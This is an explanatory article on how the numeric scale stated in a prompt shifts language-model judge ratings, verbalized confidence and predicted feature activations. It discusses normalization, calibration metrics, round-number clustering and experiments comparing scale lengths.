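# How number formats in prompts distort the scores, confidence levels and activation predictions that language models give

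## How a model's judgement becomes a number that people act on

A large language model is an AI system that writes text in reply to other text, called a prompt. People can ask for a number in the prompt, such as a grade for an essay, the model's certainty as a percentage, or a toxicity score for a comment. They use such numbers to oversee other AI systems, since a model can score thousands of outputs in the time a person needs to score a few. Researchers call a model a judge when it scores or classifies texts, often ones written by another model.

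The number a model writes depends on both its judgement and the scale, the set of numbers the prompt allows. A scale has a lower end, an upper end and permitted steps, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5 or decimals from 0 to 1. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five language models score the same texts on sixteen scales. Changing one element of the scale while keeping the rest of the prompt the same moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put roughly one text in five in a different category.

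### Three prompts

The most common case is a judge's rating. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a short, typical prompt. It tells the model to evaluate an answer for correctness, completeness and quality, and to "return only one numeric score between" two limits, such as 0 and 5. The question and the answer follow, with a reference answer if there is one. The prompt doesn't explain what a 3 means. Developers average ratings like these over a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, to compare models. Websites can use a toxicity rating to flag comments, and developers can keep only highly rated examples as training data. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) contains a prompt for this kind of filtering, which uses a 1 to 5 scale and gives more guidance. A 5 is for a precise, nearly complete explanation, and a 3 is for one that is useful but moderately broad.

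A model can also rate its confidence in its own answer, which is called verbalized confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 0 as a complete lack of confidence and 100 as certainty. Verbalized confidence is popular because many commercial models give outsiders little besides their text. When the number is low, a system can abstain, try again, or pass the question to a person. It can also show users the number so that they know how far to trust the answer.

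The third kind of number is a prediction about a language model's activations, the large arrays of internal values it computes while processing text. EleutherAI, a research group, describes sparse autoencoders as tools that decompose these activations into a sum of sparse feature directions. "Sparse" means that only a few features are active at a time, and a feature may respond to something recognisable, such as Python code. One model can write an explanation of what a feature responds to, and another can test the explanation by using it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requests these predictions as a list of numbers between 0 and 10, where 0 means no activation and 10 a very strong one. The sample reply in the prompt is 3.5, 0.0, 8.2, 1.0.

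This method is meant to check explanations that nobody has time to check by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI, where they worked, said the eventual aim was to detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment.

Researchers have often treated the scale as a minor detail. Kim and colleagues observe that people tend to choose one for convenience or to match an existing benchmark. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the activation test as using a scale of 1 to 10, but the prompt uses 0 to 10. The difference matters for a feature that is inactive on most text, because a 1 to 10 scale has no zero to represent inactivity.

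### From the prompt to the decision

Suppose a website wants to hide toxic comments. Its software sends each comment to a language model with a prompt that states a scale. Every formatting choice is made in that prompt, including the number of points, the two ends, and any use of negative numbers or decimals, as is the choice of any wording attached to the ends. Dai and Wang defined the lower end of every scale they tried as no confidence at all, so that is what 20 meant on their 20 to 100 scale. Without that wording, a model might well write 20 to express a little confidence, and the software would record none.

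The model then produces its reply in tokens, which are short strings of characters, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list. At each position the model computes a probability for every token on the list, and the program that runs the model selects one. A 7 is normally one token, 85 may be one or two depending on the model, and −0.5 usually takes several. The number format therefore affects which tokens the program chooses between and how many selections make up the number. Models also strongly favour a few round numbers, such as 90 and 95.

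The choice of token can involve chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Kim and colleagues, like Dai and Wang, set it to zero in their main experiments, so that the program takes the most likely token. Jo and colleagues kept the default or recommended sampling settings, so some of the changes they measured may be ordinary variation between runs, which would occur even if the scale stayed the same.

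Next, software has to find the number in the reply, a step programmers call parsing. In a pilot by Dai and Wang, about 8% of replies contained a non-integer or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt did not demand a whole number. Given a range, a program could take the lower figure, take the middle or discard the reply. Dai and Wang added the whole-number rule and excluded replies in the wrong format. Excluding them is reasonable, but it could bias the results if models give ranges mostly when they are unsure. Similarly, if the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the reply is "85%", the program needs a rule for converting it to 0.85.

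The software may then convert the number to a common scale, and finally someone uses it. There are three main uses:

- **Threshold:** the website hides every comment above a cut-off.
- **Average:** a developer reports a model's mean rating on a benchmark.
- **Ranking:** a researcher inspects the ten features with the best explanations.

The number of points on a scale also affects what a threshold does. A 1 to 5 scale in whole numbers has only five possible results, which convert to 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.70 therefore changes nothing, while moving it from 0.70 to 0.80 releases every comment that scored a 4.

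At this last step, a small shift in a score can matter when a large one does not. Jo and colleagues divided the converted toxicity scale into thirds: not toxic, moderately toxic and extremely toxic. In one of their examples, a text changes category when its score goes from 0.30 to 0.36, but not when it goes from 0.70 to 0.95.

### What normalization assumes

Jo and colleagues note that some earlier studies measured toxicity from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 5. To compare scores across such scales, researchers normalize them. For a raw score *r* on a scale from *a* to *b*,

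$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

The bottom of any scale becomes 0 and the top becomes 1, so a 3 on a 1 to 5 scale becomes 0.50. It is easy to forget that the scale starts at 1 and divide 3 by 5, which wrongly gives 0.60. Kim and colleagues multiply the rescaled score by 100.

The arithmetic is harmless. The assumption behind its use is that equal normalized scores express equal judgements, so that a judge with a steady opinion would land on the same normalized score whatever the scale, apart from rounding. Imagine that one judge scores one answer three times, with only the scale changed:

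| Scale in the prompt | Raw score | Normalized score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the assumption holds, the judge rated the answer middling on one occasion and very good on another. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because rounding to whole numbers on the 1 to 5 scale moves a score by at most 0.125. A judgement of 0.70, for example, corresponds to 3.8 on that scale, which rounds to 4, or 0.75. More plausibly, the judgement did not change and the assumption failed. Even then, the three numbers don't show which of them, if any, best reflects the judgement. A cut-off at 0.60 would accept the answer on two of the scales and reject it on the third.

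Normalization also magnifies small differences on narrow scales. Kim and colleagues tried a range of 6.2 to 7.2, where a score of 7.0, only 0.2 below the top, becomes 80 out of 100. On a 0 to 10 scale, a score 0.2 below the top becomes 98.

### Measuring the distortion

Researchers test whether these numbers match the facts, for instance whether answers given with high confidence are correct. They also test whether two scales give the same result for the same items. Each test has its own measures, and a change of scale affects the two sets of measures differently.

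Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing is true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one figure. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

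$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence on 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right, a gap of 0.15. It states 70% confidence on the other 40 and gets 30 (75%) right, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Expected calibration error treats the normalized number as a probability, so the choice of scale affects it. A reply of 90 counts as 0.90 on a 0 to 100 scale and as 0.75 on a 60 to 100 scale. If a model tends to write 90 on both scales, its measured calibration changes even though its behaviour has not.

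ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty, from the same replies. (They put the difference at up to about 13%, but these two figures differ by 24%.) With ten bins that each hold the same number of answers, the ECE is 0.051. Small differences in ECE between studies therefore deserve little weight unless the studies use the same binning.

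AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two correct answers score 9 and 8, and two incorrect ones score 8 and 5. Of the four possible pairs, three put the correct answer ahead and one is a tie, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Chance would produce 0.5. Subtracting 3 from every score does not change the AUROC, but if a coarser scale gives the 9 and both 8s the same value, it falls to 0.75, even though no two answers have swapped places.

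A model can score perfectly on one of these measures and no better than chance on the other. If it states 80% confidence on every question and gets 80% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold.

The simplest measure for comparing two scales is the mean absolute error, the average distance between each item's two normalized scores. The term "error" is slightly misleading, because neither score is the true value. If three comments score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on one scale and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on another, each differs by 0.2, so the mean absolute error is 0.20, a fifth of the scale.

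The Pearson correlation between those two sets of scores is nevertheless 1, the highest possible value. Correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a rising or falling straight line, and it is unaffected by adding a constant to one set or multiplying it by a positive factor. This makes it useful for comparing predicted activations between 0 and 10 with the real activations of the features that van der Ben and colleagues studied in the model Apertus-8B, which are in the hundreds or thousands. Their measure of an explanation's quality, the simulation score, is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Correlation is the wrong measure for anyone who wants to apply a fixed cut-off.

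The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can register the shift that ordinary correlation misses. It is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between items:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

In the example of the three comments, the estimated variance between comments is 0.03 and the variance within them, from one scale to the other, is 0.02, which gives an ICC of 0.6. Van der Ben and colleagues generally read 0.75 and above as good reliability and below 0.50 as poor. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the study names the version it used, because versions that measure consistency instead of absolute agreement are unaffected by a constant shift and would give 1 here.

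### Level and ranking can come apart

Kim and colleagues had a judge score eight models' answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Changing the scale from 0–5 to the unusual range 0.74–1.48 lowered the normalized scores by an average of 9.8 points out of 100. The ranking of the eight models stayed the same, but individual answers may have changed order, since each model's score is an average over hundreds of them.

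Averages can also stay the same while rankings change. Three items could score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on one scale and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on another, for an average of 0.5 on both. Van der Ben and colleagues found a real case of this pattern, although it was caused by the choice of texts and not the scale. For features of the small model Pythia-160M, the mean simulation scores on two collections of general text were close, at 0.705 and 0.674, but the ten best-scoring features on each overlapped less than random selection would predict.

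Which failure does damage depends on the decision. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's answers to Arena-Hard averaged 97.4 when scored on the 0 to 5 scale and 89.9 when scored on the 0.74 to 1.48 range. A developer choosing the best of the eight models could have used either scale, but one who required a score of at least 90 for release would have approved GPT-5-mini on the first scale and rejected it on the second, for the same answers.

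## Why models use only a few round numbers

A cut-off at 90 causes another problem, because models often give scores of exactly 90. When Dai and Wang had Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick state its confidence from 0 to 100, it wrote 90 for 35.6% of questions. Whether a rule accepts answers at 90 or only those above it would therefore change the result for more than a third of the questions.

### Confidence from 0 to 100

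That figure comes from the baseline of Dai and Wang's experiment, first posted in March 2026. Six models answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 math word problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The figures below are averages over the three tests.

| Model | Most common value | Share of replies | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Different values used |
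|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |

Multiples of five made up 88.7% to 96.5% of each model's numbers, although only 21 of the 101 permitted values are multiples of five.

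The answers were not right often enough to justify repeating a high confidence number. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100, compared with 78% of all questions, so a reply of 100 carried almost no information about whether the answer was correct.

Dai and Wang also report entropy, which measures in bits how evenly a model spreads its replies over the values. Using two values equally often gives 1 bit, using four gives 2, and using all 101 gives 6.66. The six models ranged from 0.95 to 1.88 bits.

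Some of these figures conflict. If GPT-5.2 gives its most common value 42.1% of the time and its three most common values 85.3% of the time, its entropy must be at least 1.85 bits, but the paper reports 1.42. The paper also gives Gemini 3.1 Pro an AUROC of 0.79. But the model answers 100 in two-thirds of its replies and has nearly the same accuracy on those as on the rest, so its AUROC could not be much above 0.6. Other groups have found the clustering independently, so it is not in doubt, but the exact figures should be treated with caution.

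Researchers had seen the same pattern two years earlier in models used as judges. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 100. Across 64,000 ratings, the models gave 90 and 95 far more often than values such as 92, and there were smaller peaks at other multiples of five. Most ratings were between 70 and 100, and almost none were below 60. The researchers note that school and university grades often leave the same part of the scale unused.

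Later work confirmed the narrow range and the ties it produces. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often gave more than 8 out of 10 to the responses that people or stronger models had preferred, and only slightly lower scores to the rejected ones. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 confidence replies on a 0 to 100 scale were 90 or higher.

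### The effective number of levels

Counting the different values a model uses overstates how finely it distinguishes items, because a value that appears twice counts as much as one that appears thousands of times. A better measure starts from ties. If *p_i* is the share of items that receive score *i*, the chance that two randomly chosen items both receive it is *p_i* squared. Adding these up over all the scores gives the probability of a tie, and the effective number of levels is one divided by that probability:

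$$\text{effective levels}=\frac{1}{P(\text{tie})}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A judge that uses five values equally often produces a tie one time in five, so it has five effective levels. If half of its scores are instead 95, 30% are 90 and 20% are 100, the tie probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and it has 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, effective levels.

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova et al., 2026) applied this measure to 15,406 model responses. Three judges scored every response on a 0 to 100 scale and on a 1 to 5 scale, with the same criteria in both prompts.

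| Judge | Tie probability, 0 to 100 | Effective levels, 0 to 100 | Tie probability, 1 to 5 | Effective levels, 1 to 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.143 | 7.0 | 0.240 | 4.2 |
| Nemotron-30B-A3B | 0.121 | 8.2 | 0.261 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.101 | 9.9 | 0.304 | 3.3 |

The longer scale has about twenty times as many levels as the shorter one, but in use it had between 1.7 and 3 times as many. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and multiples of five made up 74.7% of the scores from Nemotron, 95.9% from Qwen and 99.6% from DeepSeek.

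The effective number also depends less on sample size. When Gondara and colleagues kept only a third of the responses, the count of different values fell from 37 to about 28 because rare values had fewer chances to appear, but the effective number barely changed.

Ties aren't always a fault, since two equally good responses should get the same score. Even an ideal judge would produce a low effective number for a set of very similar responses. Similarity does not explain the small gap between the two scales here, because the judges scored the same responses on both. All of these scores came from greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature zero). Averaging several sampled scores would break many of the ties.

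The same calculation, applied to the shares in Dai and Wang's confidence table, gives at most about 2.0 effective levels for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.6 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. For these two models, the 101-value scale therefore produced no more effective levels than a five-point scale could.

### Round values and the favourable end

A score of 95 is both round and high, so these results mix a preference for round numbers with a preference for the favourable end of the scale. A 1 to 5 scale helps separate the two, because a model can't favour round numbers there the way it favours 90 over 91.

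Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, used such a scale to have GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies on their performance in 2024. One prompt defined 5 as the best 20% of the group, 4 as the next 20%, and so on down to 1 as the worst 20%. The model gave a 1 to only 0.2% of the executives, a 2 to 3.4%, a 3 to 49.3%, a 4 to 33.6% and a 5 to 13.5%. Rating five executives in one prompt raised the share of 1s to only 0.8%.

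Uncertainty could explain part of this, since a rater who knows little about an executive might sensibly choose the middle. But that would make both extremes rare, and 5s were more than sixty times as common as 1s. Human managers also favor high ratings. In each of ten sets of company ratings that Rilke and Sliwka collected from earlier research, no more than 2% of employees received the lowest of five ratings.

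The leniency disappeared when the prompt included an objective measure of performance. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini rated online workers who had typed out text from images that were hard to read. Each prompt gave only one worker's result on a single page, along with the average and spread for all workers. When asked to sort workers into fifths, the model still put 22.3% in the lowest group and the same share in the highest. A general tendency to avoid the digit 1 therefore can't explain the ratings of the executives. It seems to matter more whether the prompt shows how the person compares with others.

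Scores can also cluster on values that are neither round nor at the favourable end of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. On the 15 answers used to compare graders, the model gave only 3.5 or 7.5. The same two scores dominated its 150 baseline grades, although its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. The study interprets 3.5 as a fail and 7.5 as a pass.

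Some judges grade more harshly than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had five judges grade essays on six traits. No judge placed more than 9.3% of its grades for any trait in levels 4 and 5, while individual human raters placed 25.4% of their grades there. The judges' grades were bunched towards the lower end of the scale. High scores are common in stated confidence and in ratings of model responses, but not in every judging task.

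### What decoding contributes

Greedy decoding could create clustering by itself. If a model gives 95 a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% thinly over nearby numbers, greedy decoding will output 95 every time.

Dai and Wang tested this by running GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick on MMLU at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. The share of multiples of five on the 0 to 100 scale fell only from 94.2% to 88.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 88.7% to 81.4% for LLaMA-4-Maverick. If every value were equally likely, it would be about 21%. Greedy decoding therefore sharpens the preference for round numbers but does not create it. (The two starting figures are identical to the paper's averages over all three tests, so they may not be for MMLU alone.)

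Dai and Wang also took the most likely tokens at the point where a model states its confidence, and added up the probability on multiples of five. The totals for LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B were 92.4% and 94.1% on the 0 to 100 scale, and 67.3% and 69.8% on a 0 to 20 scale.

They attribute the drop to the shorter scale having fewer round numbers. Yet multiples of five make up a slightly larger share of that scale, at 5 of its 21 values. The difference may lie near the top, where most of their models' replies fall. Between 90% and 100% of full confidence, the longer scale includes three multiples of five (90, 95 and 100), while the shorter one has only 18, 19 and 20. On the shorter scale, a model that is highly but not fully confident therefore has to use a number that is not a multiple of five.

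This analysis shows that the preference is already in the model's probabilities before the program selects a token. Dai and Wang also take it as evidence that models copy the frequency of numbers in their training text, but the analysis can't show that because they didn't measure those frequencies. They report correlations of 0.93 and 0.91 between the probability on multiples of five and the share of multiples of five in the written replies. A close match is expected when the program writes the most likely token, whatever made that token likely. They also don't explain how they treated numbers that take more than one token. If a model writes 95 as a 9 followed by a 5, the first token doesn't determine whether the number is a multiple of five.

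### What post-training contributes

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations. Comparing the model before and after post-training can show at which stage a habit appears.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models, some base and some instruction-tuned, to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The smaller base models mostly answered 8 or 10, so post-training can't be the only reason models favor a few numbers. However, the prompts included two worked examples with confidence scores, and the models may have partly copied those scores. The instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than the base models and had a larger average calibration error (0.287 against 0.191).

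*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models, with or without the usual chat format, and calls post-training the root cause. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared matched pairs of base and tuned models and found that confidence was higher after tuning, but calibration did not change uniformly. Post-training is therefore a plausible reason that confidence values crowd near the top of the scale, but these comparisons don't explain why the values are round.

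Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and a stated maximum. Ansari computed the probability of every permitted number directly instead of collecting replies, which removes chance variation from the measurement. In all 15 matched pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, spread its probability fairly evenly over the numbers from 1 to 30, while the tuned version gave 17 a probability of almost 1.

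Decoding again made little difference. Discarding the least likely tokens before sampling, as many programs do, added only about 0.035 to the distance from an even distribution, while tuning added between 0.115 and 0.831. The measure runs from 0 to nearly 1.

Post-training thus seems to concentrate a model's choices on fewer numbers, even when the task gives no reason to prefer any of them. But the tuned models in this study avoided round numbers. When the maximum was 100, they gave almost no probability to multiples of ten (excluding the endpoint 100). The base models gave those multiples 92% of the probability they would get if every number were equally likely.

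### Training text and human habits

One possible explanation is that models write 95 often because people do in the text the models are trained on. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted percentages in a sample of the Pile, a large collection of training text for language models. It found peaks at every multiple of five and ten, with especially large ones at 50, 95 and 100. The paper mentions several possible sources, including phrases such as "100% organic", computer code and the "95% confidence interval" of scientific writing. Few of these express how sure someone is of an answer.

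How often numbers appear in text may help explain the models' favourite values, but frequency alone would also make 50 a favourite, and the judges that Stureborg and colleagues tested rarely gave scores below 60. The frequency of first digits fits even less well. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that numbers in a large training collection start with small digits more often than large ones, and that models reproduce this bias in numerical problems. If models carried the same bias into ratings, they would favour scores that begin with 1 or 2.

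Ansari's results are further evidence that models don't favour round numbers simply because those numbers are common. If they did, base models should also favour round numbers when picking random numbers, but they did not favour multiples of ten. Frequency could still matter within a particular context, since models may have learned which numbers people write in, for example, a grade or a statement of confidence. Ansari tested pairs of small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

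People round in such contexts. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied an American survey that asks people for the percent chance of future events. The working paper reports that the answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. About half of the respondents round less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale. Rounding may also depend on skill. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which typical forecasters favoured multiples of 10%, while the most accurate ones were most likely to use single percentage points.

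A model trained on human writing could learn to round numbers and rate generously, as people do. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models rate chief executives leniently because public writing about business leaders is mostly favourable. Stureborg and colleagues call the origin of round-number bias an open question. Both explanations remain conjecture, because similar behaviour in people and models doesn't establish that one caused the other. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts with different number frequencies and compare their ratings, which none of these studies did.

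## How many points the scale should have

If models use only a few values of a long scale, a shorter one might work just as well. Experiments from 2026 disagree about how short it should be:

| What the models rated | Scales compared | Measure | Best scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items from six benchmarks, which people rated too | 0–5, 0–10, 0–100 | Agreement with people who used the same scale | 0–5 |
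| Confidence in their own answers | 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50, 0–100 | Separation of correct from incorrect answers | 0–20 |
| Sentiment and toxicity of sentences | 1–7, −3 to 3, 0–1, 0–100 | Distance from average human ratings on a 1–7 scale | 0–1 and 0–100 |

Only the 0 to 100 scale appears in every row, and no two rows use the same measure.

### People and models on the same scales

In the first experiment, twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same items on all three scales. The items tested six kinds of judgement: how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is, how sound a moral choice is, how truthful an answer is, how well a reply follows instructions, and how good a summary is. The students waited about a week or more before switching scales, which made it harder to remember their earlier scores.

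The two groups' ratings agreed most closely on the 0 to 5 scale, where the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. The average gap between the groups was 11.1% of the scale on 0 to 5, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10.

The 0 to 5 scale did only slightly better than 0 to 100 overall, and it came first on four of the six benchmarks. The 0 to 100 scale did better on sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905), and 0 to 10 did best on instruction following even though it was the worst scale overall.

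The poor overall result for 0 to 10 may come more from the students' ratings than from the models'. The students agreed with one another least on that scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.941, compared with 0.957 on 0 to 5 and 0.953 on 0 to 100. The models agreed with one another slightly more on 0 to 10 than on the other two scales. A developer who already has human ratings on another scale therefore can't assume that switching the judge to 0 to 5 will bring its scores closer to those ratings.

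The students could use fractions on every scale, and the instruction-following prompt let the models use one decimal place, which makes 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. So the experiment compared ranges more than numbers of points, and it doesn't show that a judge restricted to whole numbers from 0 to 5 would do well.

### Confidence on five scales

Dai and Wang required whole numbers, so their five scales have different numbers of points (6, 11, 21, 51 and 101). They tested the six models from their baseline and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a smaller model with a different architecture. Each model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point between scales, so the differences below come from the stated confidence, not from changes in accuracy.

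Their main measure, metacognitive efficiency, comes from psychology. Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking. Suppose a person has to say whether an image contains a faint pattern. Psychologists measure how well the person tells the two kinds of image apart with a number called d′ ("d-prime"), which is 0 for pure guessing and rises with skill. They then work out what d′ would be needed to explain how well the person's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. This second number is meta-d′, and efficiency is the ratio of the two:

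$$\text{metacognitive efficiency}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers, and a ratio of 0 means their confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is correct.

To calculate meta-d′, Dai and Wang choose a cut-off and call any confidence above it high. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct answers with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of incorrect answers with high confidence. They convert both to positions on the standard bell curve, written *z*, and subtract:

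$$\text{meta-}d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

If 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09.

The table shows averages over all seven models, except for the calibration errors, which Dai and Wang report only for the original six.

| Scale | meta-d′ | Metacognitive efficiency | Expected calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
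| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0 to 20 scale had the highest efficiency for every model. For the original six, it also came first on each of the three tests. Its lead over the 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Dai and Wang contrast this with research on human questionnaires, which they say favours five to seven categories.

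The efficiency ratio is harder to interpret here than in psychology, where d′ comes from the person's answers to the task. Dai and Wang compute d′ from the stated confidence as well, using what they call the model's own decision criterion, but they don't say where that criterion lies. A new scale can therefore change d′, the ratio's denominator, even when the model's answers are as good as before.

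This seems to have happened with LLaMA-4-Scout. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 raised its meta-d′ by only 2%, from 1.52 to 1.55, but raised its efficiency by 9%, from 0.76 to 0.83. Dividing meta-d′ by efficiency implies that d′ fell from about 2.00 to 1.87, although accuracy rose slightly. These d′ values are approximate because the published figures are averages over three tests. The change in meta-d′ is the safer guide, and it is about 6% for the seven models together.

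Even that gain is close in size to the discrepancies in the paper's figures. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ on the 0 to 100 scale is 1.95, 1.75 and 1.68 on the three tests, which averages 1.79, but Dai and Wang report an average of 1.84. That 0.05 difference is more than half of the 0.08 that GPT-5.2 gained from the shorter scale.

### Where the cut-offs fall

Dai and Wang set the cut-off for high confidence at 0.90 or 0.95 after normalization, and a score has to be strictly above it. The scales have very different numbers of values in that region:

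| Scale | Raw values above 0.90 | Raw values above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 19, 20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0–100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

A 9 out of 10 is exactly 0.90, so it counts as low confidence. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A model gives 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, with the following certainty:

| Certainty | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
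|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 40 | 20 |
| 95% | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | 20 | 60 |

On the 0 to 20 scale, the model writes 20, 19 and 14. With the cut-off at 0.90, the first two count as high, so the hit rate is 80%, the false-alarm rate is 40% and meta-d′ is 1.09. The 0 to 100 scale gives the same result with 100, 95 and 70. On the 0 to 10 scale, the model has to round 95% to 9 or 10. If it writes 9, only the answers with 100% confidence count as high. The hit rate drops to 40%, the false-alarm rate to 20% and meta-d′ to 0.59. The AUROC is 0.70 on all three scales because the order of the answers doesn't change.

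The 0 to 50 scale has a similar problem. A model biased toward multiples of five will tend to write 45 when it is highly but not fully confident, and 45 out of 50 is also exactly 0.90. The cut-off could therefore partly explain why 0 to 20 did better than both 0 to 10 and 0 to 50. It is less likely to explain the weak result of 0 to 5, where a certainty of 95% rounds up to 5 and counts as high.

Rescaling alone also doesn't give the 0 to 20 scale a higher meta-d′ than the 0 to 100 scale. If a model writes 95 on one and 19 on the other, both answers fall on the same side of both cut-offs. But models may not convert so exactly. The two LLaMA-4 models most often write 90 on the 0 to 100 scale, which is exactly at the lower cut-off. If they sometimes write 19 instead of 18 for the same certainty on the 0 to 20 scale, those answers move from low to high confidence. Meta-d′ could then rise or fall,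 depending on how many of those answers are correct, without any change in what the model knows.

On the three shortest scales, only the top value counts at the 0.95 cut-off, and it covers a different range of certainty on each scale. With ordinary rounding, 10 out of 10 means anything from 95% up, and 20 out of 20 means anything from 97.5% up. Dai and Wang say they report results for both cut-offs, but their tables give only one figure per scale and don't label the cut-off.

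AUROC would avoid the problem, since it takes account of every value and needs no cut-off. Dai and Wang report it only for the 0 to 100 scale, and they leave an analysis across all possible cut-offs to future work. Their calibration errors for the five scales don't depend on a cut-off either, and these also favour 0 to 20 for all six models. However, most of that advantage comes from the way they bin the answers. The figures below are for MMLU with ten bins:

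| Model | Bins | ECE, 0–100 | ECE, 0–20 | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Equal width | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal number of answers | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal width | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.033 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | Equal number of answers | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.003 |

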